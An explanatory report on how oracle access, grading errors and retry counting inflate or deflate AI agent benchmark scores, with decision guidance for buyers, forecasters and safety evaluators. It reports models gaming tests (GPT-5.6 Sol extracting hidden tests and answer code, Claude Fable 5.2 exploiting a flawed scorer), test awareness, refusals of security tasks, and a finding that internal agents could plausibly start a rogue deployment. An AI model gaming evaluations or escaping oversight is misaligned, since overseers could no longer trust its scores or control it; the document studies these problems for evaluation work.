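Refusals can lower a model's score regardless of its ability. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from security tasks and found that one model had refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The harness had recorded these refusals as ordinary failures. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve the tasks it refused.

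*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026), a November 2026 audit of two public leaderboards, including the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), found scoring software that produced the same kind of error. On a test in which agents change flight bookings for a simulated customer, HAL's general-purpose agent trailed an agent built for the test by 13 points. The scorer ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often finished without triggering it. HAL had therefore graded only 51% of that agent's conversations and stored the rest as failures.

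When Liu graded the missing conversations, the agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. Most of that gain came from tasks where the correct outcome left the database unchanged, so an agent could pass by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change to the database, the rate rose from 28% to 33%, and the agent made the required change in all 23 newly recognised successes.

Regrading can introduce errors. On the second leaderboard, τ²-bench, a regrading tool misread four files of saved telephone-support runs and rebuilt their environments without the customer's tools. It still printed a result, with scores 59 to 82 points lower.

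Liu also found that in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records, HAL's software had added the scorer's reference actions to the list of actions the agent took, which could mislead a transcript reviewer. In 58 of those records, the agent had used no tools, yet the list showed the complete correct sequence. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problems and added warnings, but left the archived data unchanged.

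A similar fault can raise scores instead. The harness in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) checked the database a second time, after the benchmark's own scorer had loaded the reference solution into it. Correcting this error reduced the recorded success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The agents never saw the solution, so the higher score came from a scoring error and not from oracle information.

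Grading faults can hide an oracle gap. If a harness fails to grade half of all runs, regardless of how they went, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 5. If the scorer passes nearly everything, the agent will score close to 100% with or without oracle information. Before measuring the gap, an evaluator should therefore check that every run reached a working scorer.

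## Reporting scores with and without oracle access

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR (2026) got about 11.3 hours when it counted runs with detected cheating as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It published both numbers and said that neither was a robust measurement.

### How one model got three time horizons

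An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from human time. The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

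where t is the human time, b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%.

The horizon estimate becomes unstable when an agent passes most of the tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 80% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 280 hours, although no task took longer than eight. If the agent succeeded on 70% of the eight-hour tasks instead, its horizon would be about 30 hours. Reclassifying a few runs on long tasks can therefore change the estimate severalfold. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

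| Runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The definition also covers tricks that involve no oracle information, so the three estimates don't isolate the effect of leaked answers.

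Each way of counting these runs has a fault. Counting them as successes credits the model for answers that only the test contained. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which proved wrong for many tasks in Cursor's and Dreadnode's experiments. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator testing the same model might get different results from METR's under all three methods.

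According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate alone would place the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Readers given only the 270-hour estimate would instead think it could complete projects that take a person nearly seven working weeks. Reporting all three estimates shows readers that this test can't settle how capable the model is. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

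Other uncertainties in time horizons look small compared with this one. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but METR still has to decide how to count a run that used a leaked answer.

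### Two fields that already label the help

Navigation researchers have for years reported scores with and without oracle help. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2018) tested agents that follow written directions through simulated versions of real buildings. An agent succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. The "oracle success rate" also credits an agent that comes within three metres and then walks on, as if someone had told it when to stop. The difference between the two rates measures how often an agent reached the goal but failed to recognise it. A coding agent makes the same kind of mistake when it writes a correct patch and then submits a different one.

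*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) recommends similar labels for scores from image classifiers that must handle a kind of image missing from their training data, such as sketches when the training data contains only photographs. Some researchers chose a classifier's settings by checking its accuracy on labelled sketches, which a user would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked them to mark such results as oracle selection and to limit how often the test data could influence a choice. In their own experiments, they reported oracle selection separately from selection that used only the training data.

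### A report that a reader could copy

The table below applies both ideas to an agent. The numbers are invented for a benchmark of 200 tasks with a limit of five attempts. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Illustrative result | Score | Score after transcript review | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no verdict (average of five runs) | 52% (46–58) | 49% (43–55) | $1.20 |
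| Five separate attempts, the agent chooses one | 57% (50–64) | 54% (47–61) | $6.30 |
| Up to five attempts, with a verdict after each | 71% (65–77) | 66% (59–73) | $3.00 |

The 52% is pass@1, the success rate a user can expect from a single run. A user who pays for five runs and lets the agent choose among them can expect 57%. The 71% applies only to someone who can check each answer as reliably as the scorer does. Verdicts also save money in this example because the agent stops at its first success instead of always making five attempts. If a developer published only the last row, a buyer with no such check would overestimate the agent's success rate and underestimate its cost.

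For the review column, the evaluator counts a pass as a failure if it relied on forbidden information, such as a fix found online. Verdicts are allowed in the last row, so using one is not a violation there. CAISI suggests that evaluators can find and discard runs with violations when violations are rare, and automatically score those runs as failures when violations are common. METR's 71-hour estimate shows the problem with discarding runs when violations are common. If the evaluator has also rerun the tasks with the channel closed, that score should appear beside the reclassified one.

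The report should also state the difference between the 57% and 71% scores, with an interval calculated task by task as in the previous section. If the agent solved 34 tasks only with verdicts and 6 only without them, the difference is 14 points, with an interval of 8 to 20. Some of the 14 points may come from continuing in one conversation instead of starting each attempt afresh. To isolate the oracle gap, the evaluator would have to run the same five-attempt conversation without verdicts.

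### The settings behind the numbers

The same model can produce a different table in another harness. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, define an agent as a model coupled with a harness and argue that performance belongs to the pair. A score published under the model's name alone therefore omits half of what produced it. For oracle information, these are the main settings to disclose, with sample entries for the last row of the table above:

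| Setting | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Up to five submissions per task, all in one conversation |
| What the scorer returns, and when | "Correct" or "incorrect" after each submission, without test names or error messages |
| Who picks the final answer | The harness keeps the first submission that passes |
| Network access | Package downloads from a fixed copy of the registry; all other traffic blocked |
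| Hints | The bug report only, with no file names; full prompt attached |
| Tasks used for tuning | 30 separate tasks, none of them among the 200 scored |

Network access is easy to overlook. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it offline. It learned this from transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a setting. CAISI now recommends that benchmark developers publish a specification of what agents may use and which rules the prompt should contain.

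Readers also need the exact wording of those rules. In its old prompt for CVE-Bench, CAISI told agents to use only the information and files provided. But human researchers often download a program's source code to study a vulnerability, and CAISI thought it reasonable for agents to do the same. Agents that obeyed the prompt were at a disadvantage to those that ignored it. The new rule allows agents to download the source code but not to look up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. Under another new rule, an agent fails if it causes the required damage by some other means, such as a generic attack that overloads the server.

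A single line in a prompt can matter as much as a rule. For example, the sentence about a benchmark made Claude Fable 5.2 take fewer shortcuts. This problem may be growing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

METR's published method is a good model for tuning. METR chooses the harness and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then runs the agent on a larger, separate test set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives comparable information about jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Half the prompts in each fixed test set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Six days after publication, OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training.

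### What developers and evaluators publish

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0% on SRE-Bench on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch figures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% and 68.7%. Readers need both figures, since applying the retry formula to Sol's first-attempt score would have given 96% within four attempts instead of 68.7%. But it is unclear from "within four" whether the model learned that it had failed before it tried again.

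On ExploitBench, a security benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it also tested the model on a newer set of 20 vulnerabilities, where noze reports a score of 39%. The lower score is a reason not to rely on the 100% alone, but the two tests used different tasks, so the 61-point drop does not measure the effect of oracle access. The new vulnerabilities may be harder, and the model may have remembered the old ones from training. The lower score is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 vulnerabilities.

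OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page features Terminal-Bench 4.0 for coding. In tests by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 exploited the flawed scorer of one of that benchmark's programming tasks. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the function the scorer measured and tailored its program to the evaluation data. One flawed task has little effect on a total score, but a reader can't tell how many passes came from such exploits unless the developer also reports a score after transcript review.

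Developers' choice of budget also affects what a score means. In an August 2026 document on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, but safety at the lowest effort it deploys. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case in both, but a customer who uses the default effort should expect lower capability than the published score suggests.

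OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card comes closest to the reporting table in its results on multi-turn jailbreaks, which show the model's success as a function of the attacker's budget. With a budget of n attacks, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A similar curve for a coding agent, showing the share of tasks solved at one, two and five attempts, would let readers find the score for their own budget.

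Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave search scores before and after an additional transcript review. Its card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a summary by an outside evaluator, METR (2026), which judges the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. METR discloses that this judgment rests mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic, which had the chance to review and edit the summary.

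In the hardest network test in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), agents had to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI deliberately planted no way in, so the test lacked the usual assurance that a benchmark task has a solution. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI disclosed several conditions that made the test easier: it had switched off the model's security safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

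Even a perfect score needs a confidence interval, because twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Disclosing that the agent had oracle information warns readers that its score may be too high, but they would need runs without that information to know how much it helped.

Readers also have to check which measure each score uses, since one report can use several. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the average success rate on one set of tasks rose from 27% to 59%, and that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges in another set "at least once". The 59% is an average over runs, while the 20 of 22 is a pass@k result, which means little without the number of attempts.

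### Cost, comparability and secrecy

Evaluators may object that running these extra conditions takes too much work. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day in theory. In practice, the whole process takes at least one or two weeks, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to check the flagged runs. Every extra condition adds to that work.

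The three rows of the reporting table require only two sets of runs. The five attempts without verdicts supply both the 52% and the 57%, and cost $1,260 for 200 tasks. The runs with verdicts cost another $600, before transcript review. An evaluator who can't afford this could run the verdict condition on 50 randomly chosen tasks for $150. The margin of error on the 14-point difference would then roughly double, from 6 points to 12, so the smaller sample can detect only large gaps.

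Transcript review may find less cheating as models improve. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Evaluators still have to read transcripts to know whether this holds on their own benchmark. Even an agent that never cheats can score higher if the harness gives it hidden-test verdicts or uses hidden tests to select its answer.

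New reporting rules can also make new scores incomparable with older ones. Evaluators can reduce this problem by still reporting the old score, clearly labeled, and rerunning a few older models under the new conditions. METR does something similar by publishing its original series of time horizons alongside the current one, which uses a larger set of tasks.

Oracle information can distort a trend because it doesn't affect all models equally. An error that affected every model equally would do little harm to the trend. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of METR's horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though the horizons themselves were less stable. But GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness, so the choice of counting rule probably matters more for Sol than for its predecessors.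 Extra attempts can even reverse a ranking, as they did for the two hypothetical agents earlier, so the old comparison may not have been worth preserving.

The need to keep tasks secret is a stronger reason to withhold transcripts than to withhold settings. Transcripts can reveal tasks and solutions, which may then end up in a later model's training data. CAISI suggests sharing the transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. Even a subset lets outsiders look for problems. SWE-bench's public logs, for example, let users assess how the leak through project histories had affected the leaderboard. Where evaluators can't share any transcripts, CAISI recommends describing the configuration and the review method. Most of the settings listed above reveal nothing about a task's content, and METR explained how GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated without identifying the tasks.

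Commercial confidentiality is harder to deal with. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Evaluators working under such terms should state, next to the scores, who could edit or block the report.

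## Which score fits which decision

A reader with several scores for one agent can choose among them by asking three questions:

1. Who will use the agent, and what can they check?
2. What does a failed attempt cost?
3. Is it worse to overestimate the agent or to underestimate it?

The help an agent gets in a test should depend on what its user can check, and the way attempts are counted should depend on how much harm a failure does. If a failure wastes only some computing, one success in five tries is worth having, but if a failure deletes a customer's records, a later success does not make up for it. People often can't be sure what users will check or how many times users will try. In that case, a buyer should usually assume less help, and someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release should assume more.

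### Buying an agent

Most buyers should start with pass@1 from runs in which the agent saw no test verdicts, because they will receive one answer and have no hidden tests. A buyer with a deployable check, such as a good test suite, can use a higher score if the agent had a check of similar quality during the evaluation. A score obtained with the benchmark's own hidden tests overstates the performance even this buyer can expect, because the buyer's tests will sometimes accept a wrong answer.

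A team also has to weigh the success rate against the full cost of the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long agent runs, divides the total cost, including failed attempts, recovery and review, by the number of successes. In the sample report from the previous section, one attempt solved 52% of tasks at $1.20 per task, and five attempts with the agent choosing one solved 57% at $6.30 per task. If an engineer spends $20 of time reviewing each final patch, a success costs about $41 with one attempt and $46 with five. The extra five percentage points cost $5.10 more per task, or $102 for each additional bug fixed, which may be worth paying for a serious bug but not for a trivial one.

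### When a mistake can't be undone

A bad patch does little damage if someone reads it before it goes live, but an agent that issues refunds or cancels bookings by itself can do harm on its first wrong attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on customer service for an online shop and an airline, with simulated customers. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, so if the agent exchanges the wrong item, a second attempt can't fix the mistake.

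pass@k hides this problem. Every test run starts with a fresh copy of the shop's database, so an agent that exchanges the wrong item in seven runs and the right one in the eighth gets full credit for k = 8. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out, the standard formula assumes that earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones.

For work that requires consistency, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

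pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the share of all groups of k runs that contain no failure. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the true value is p^k, which falls quickly:

| Success rate per attempt | All 8 succeed | All 50 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 92% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

An agent that succeeds on 90% of single attempts will complete eight tasks without a mistake less than half the time. To have a 90% chance of completing all eight, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of single attempts.

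The estimate is very coarse for a single task. With ten runs and k = 8, ten successes give 100%, nine give 20% and eight give 2%. For an agent whose true success rate is 90%, these estimates average out to 43%, so the measure works over a large set of tasks. Raising the observed pass rate to the eighth power gives smoother estimates, but they would average about 55%, which makes the agent seem more consistent than it is.

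pass^k repeats one task, while a working day consists of different ones, and the two can give very different answers. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so there must have been some tasks it got right nearly every time and others it rarely did. A shop that gave it eight requests picked at random would still have had only a 2% chance of eight correct outcomes. The 25% is encouraging only if the shop can identify the kinds of request the agent handles reliably and send the rest to a person.

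Newer models are still inconsistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, sorted into tiers labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of the 48 "go" tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 15 in all three. A buyer who saw only the first figure, pass@3, would think the agent could handle 11 tasks on which it sometimes fails.

A consistent agent can also repeat mistakes that the scorer misses. *τ-bench* compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. An agent can therefore pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows with 507 tasks and 20 trials of each, also compares database states. An agent fails if it makes any incorrect change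 beyond the required ones, such as canceling an unrelated order while completing a refund.

Neither pass@1 nor pass^k distinguishes an agent that stops and asks for help from one that refunds the wrong order. Suppose agent X succeeds on 90% of requests and takes a harmful action on 5%, while agent Y succeeds on 85% and takes a harmful action on 1%. Both hand the remaining requests to a person at no cost. Y is the better choice if one harmful action costs more than 1.25 successes are worth, as mistaken payments often will. A company that lets an agent act without approval should therefore ask for the rate of harmful failures as well as the success rate. It could also require approval before any permanent action, which makes some harmful failures harmless but takes staff time.

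### Ranking models

A fair ranking gives every model the same help and the same number of attempts, under the conditions closest to the intended use. Help from the test can change the order, as it did for Composer 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor's runs. A publisher that doesn't know what its readers can check should publish the rankings with and without this help when they differ.

Consistency can also depend on the type of task. In *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on "stop" tasks and steadier on "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse pattern. GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on "stop" tasks, so it solved each one in all three attempts or in none. A ranking of these models for work where the agent must know when to stop should use their results on "stop" tasks and include success rate as well as consistency, because an agent that always fails is also consistent.

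### Forecasting progress

A forecaster compares scores from different years, so the help agents get and the number of attempts they are allowed should stay constant. The forecaster also has to decide whether progress on tasks that a computer can check is good evidence of progress on work that needs human judgement.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers both kinds of task. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

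Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Apparently a design can approach or clear METR's bar without being useful to the staff. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Oracle information is one reason to expect the difference. When a computer can check answers, developers can train a model by rewarding correct ones, and users can let it retry until it passes, but someone choosing a research direction may wait months for any sign of whether the choice was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around 2024, but similarly warns that tasks that are harder to verify may not have seen the same speed-up.

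OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on tasks in METR's original set, which were easier to check.

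Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models can complete are 33 times as long as estimates from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam converted scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons instead of measuring the horizons directly, and because the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more than how easy they are to check. But OpenAI's own comparison also shows a gap in the same direction.

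A forecast depends on whether the ratio stays constant. If it stays at 33 and horizons double every four months, agents would reach a given task length in real work about 20 months after reaching it on the benchmark. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in the extrapolations. If so, the delay would keep lengthening, though a few months of data from one company can't establish a trend.

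In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler concluded that the benchmark's growth rate is more certain than its level, but could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. Those people would finish faster, which would make hard tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the doubling time. A forecaster can reasonably extend the benchmark's trend for checkable tasks, but needs separate evidence for research judgement.

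### Ruling out a dangerous capability

Developers and governments also test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Underestimating the model can lead to a release that nobody can take back, whereas overestimating it can lead to needless restrictions on a useful product. Evaluators therefore have a reason to give the agent more help than its users would have.

If an agent fails even with generous oracle help, this supports the claim that it lacks the ability being tested. The argument is that correct extra information can't make an ideal agent worse, so an agent that fails with the help should also fail without it. Later users may also find better prompts, tools or training methods than the evaluators did, and generous help can stand in for some of those improvements.

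A score measured with generous help gives an upper bound only on what an agent could achieve by improving at the part of the task that the help replaces. The earlier formula for location hints, f·e, shows why. Suppose the agent finds the right place 20% of the time (f) and, once there, completes the task 5% of the time (e). It then succeeds 1% of the time unaided and 5% of the time when told where to look. Later users can't raise its success rate above 5% by improving its search alone, but they may also find ways to raise e, and the score with the hint doesn't limit those gains.

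The argument fails if the agent made poor use of the help. The weak agents on CVE-Bench, for example, gained almost nothing from a description of each vulnerability. An evaluator can check for this by giving the same kind of help on easier tasks. If it doesn't raise the score there, failure on the hard tasks is weak evidence about what a better-prepared agent could do with the help. The evaluator can also read the transcripts to look for refusals and broken tools.

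*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't set upper bounds on capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, has succeeded. Its example is an early security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of one common type of vulnerability, a result it attributes to weak elicitation. The objection means that a failed test can't prove a model lacks a capability, but failure after strong elicitation is still better evidence of this than failure after none.

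Small samples also weaken the claim. If an agent fails all 60 of its attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would succeed at least once in another 60 attempts 95% of the time. An evaluator could therefore find the result reassuring if the concern is someone with only one attempt, but not if that person can make many.

A model that succeeds with generous help may not be dangerous without it. For example, it may recognise a flaw in a function the evaluator has picked out but be useless at searching the whole program for one. After such a success, the evaluator should remove the help one piece at a time until the agent has only what the users in question could obtain. If the agent still succeeds, the concern that it is dangerous in their hands is justified.

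### How evaluators make the argument in practice

In 2024, METR published guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities. METR wanted to measure what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, because people might modify a stolen or openly released model, and a large number of users would try many prompts. Under the guidelines, evaluators improve the agent on one set of tasks and then test it on another.

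METR's guidelines treated failures differently depending on their cause. If the agent refused, or a bug cut off its instructions, evaluators could repair the run, repeat it or count it as a success. If the agent misunderstood a difficult technical idea, they would try to fix the weakness on the development tasks but count any remaining test failures as failures. METR also suggested having another team try to beat the final score, to test the claimed limit. It described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

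In a 2025 evaluation, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting reward hacks, METR's term for cheating on a task, as successes raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks instead raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR then projected OpenAI's progress under pessimistic assumptions and got a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the catastrophic risks it was considering, so its conclusion did not depend on how it counted reward hacks.

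METR treated these benchmark results as rough upper bounds because it had found that agents rarely do as well in messy real situations. The results are a reasonable bound on how an ordinary deployed agent will perform, but a user might still get more from the model than METR did. To cover that possibility, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurance, which METR had not verified, that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

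The same reasoning would not have worked for GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later, because METR's estimates for that model ranged from below the 20-hour mark to above it.

METR has since widened its independent assessments. For its first Frontier Risk Report, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and studied their alignment and monitoring as well as their abilities. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. Once evaluators can't rule out the ability, they have to ask whether the agents would use it and whether anyone would notice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that researchers understood far less about how to support arguments on these two questions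 than about how to support claims that agents lack an ability.

Some recent evaluations still use generous conditions. OpenAI has used maximum reasoning effort, and the UK AI Security Institute has run network tests with safeguards switched off. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends documenting the elicitation and giving outsiders the transcripts. It also suggests setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for a state attacker who might have better data than the evaluators, such as a private database of vulnerabilities.

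### How soon an attacker learns that an attempt worked

Some attackers can rehearse on a private copy of the target software and see at once whether an attempt worked. For them, pass@k is a realistic score, because a harness that tells the agent whether each attempt worked matches real conditions, as it can for an engineer with a good test suite. The score is too high if failed attempts alert the defenders, or if success is hard to recognise, as when an intruder can't tell whether a stolen file is the one they wanted.

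Other misuse would require slow and costly physical work before anyone knew whether the agent's advice was right. A failure might take months to appear, and the user might not be able to tell which step had gone wrong. If the agent learns immediately during a test whether each answer is correct, it has information that this user would lack.

If an attempt works 10% of the time, someone who can make 50 attempts and recognise success has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once, while someone who can make only two has a 19% chance. If the work consists of eight steps that must all be right, 90% accuracy on each step gives a 43% chance of success, as in the earlier example. Even a 19% or 43% chance may be unacceptable when the possible harm is very large. An expert may also recognise bad advice without trying it, so the evaluator should specify the user's skill as well as the number of attempts.

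Evaluators can't test dangerous physical work by carrying it out in full, which may help explain why some results remain inconclusive. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models in 2025. OpenAI, for instance, could not rule out that GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent could help someone create biological weapons. The companies could not prove that their models posed such risks either, but they judged that underestimating the models would be worse than overestimating them.

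### Testing safeguards

A safeguard test measures how often attackers can get a model to give help it should refuse. In many tests, a grader judges whether a reply was harmful, and an automated attacker may use that judgement to improve its next attempt. A real attacker can recognise a refusal, but may not know whether a confident answer is correct.

Suppose 5% of attempts get past the safeguards and 30% of the resulting answers are correct. An attacker who makes up to 100 attempts and sees the grader's judgement will find a correct answer 78% of the time. An attacker who can't judge the answers and stops at the first one will almost certainly get an answer, but it will be correct only 30% of the time. The 78% figure is realistic when the attacker can test each answer immediately, for instance by running it as a program. Otherwise, it is an upper estimate.

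An evaluator can first run the attacks with the grader's help. If they still fail, the safeguards have passed a harder test than the same attacker could pose without that help. If they succeed, the evaluator should repeat them with only the signals the product would give. The limit on attempts should also match the product, since a company may ban an account after a series of blocked requests, though someone who has downloaded a model's weights faces no such limit.

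A run of failed attacks is limited evidence, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) offers a way to calculate its strength. It compares the probability of the result if risk is elevated with its probability if risk is acceptable. Suppose one attack in 100 succeeds when risk is elevated and one in 10,000 when it is acceptable. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the odds that risk is elevated fall about twentyfold, but if only 30 are run and all fail, the odds fall by about a quarter.

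Three hundred rewordings of one attack provide less evidence than 300 independent attacks. If real attackers have a method that the evaluator never tried, the evaluator's attacks would be about equally likely to fail whether or not the system is vulnerable to that method, so even many failures would hardly change the odds that it is.

The table gives a starting point for each decision.

| Decision | Help in the test | Attempts and measure | If unsure |
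|---|---|---|---|
| Buying an agent whose work is hard to check | Only what the user could supply | One attempt (pass@1) | Assume less help |
| Buying an agent whose work a reliable tool can check | The same tool, available during the run | As many attempts as the user will pay for, with their full cost | Assume the check will accept some wrong answers |
| Letting an agent take permanent actions | Only what it will have on the job | All attempts must succeed (pass^k); also the rate of harmful failures | Require approval first |
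| Ranking models | The same for every model, close to the intended use | The same number for every model | Publish both rankings |
| Forecasting progress | The same in every year | The same in every year, with separate trends for tasks that are easy and hard to check | Trust the trend more than the level |
| Ruling out a dangerous capability | Generous help; if the agent succeeds, remove it piece by piece | As many as a determined user could make | Assume more help |
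| Testing safeguards | The grader's judgement first, then only what an attacker would see | As many as an attacker could make before a ban | Assume a more skilled attacker |
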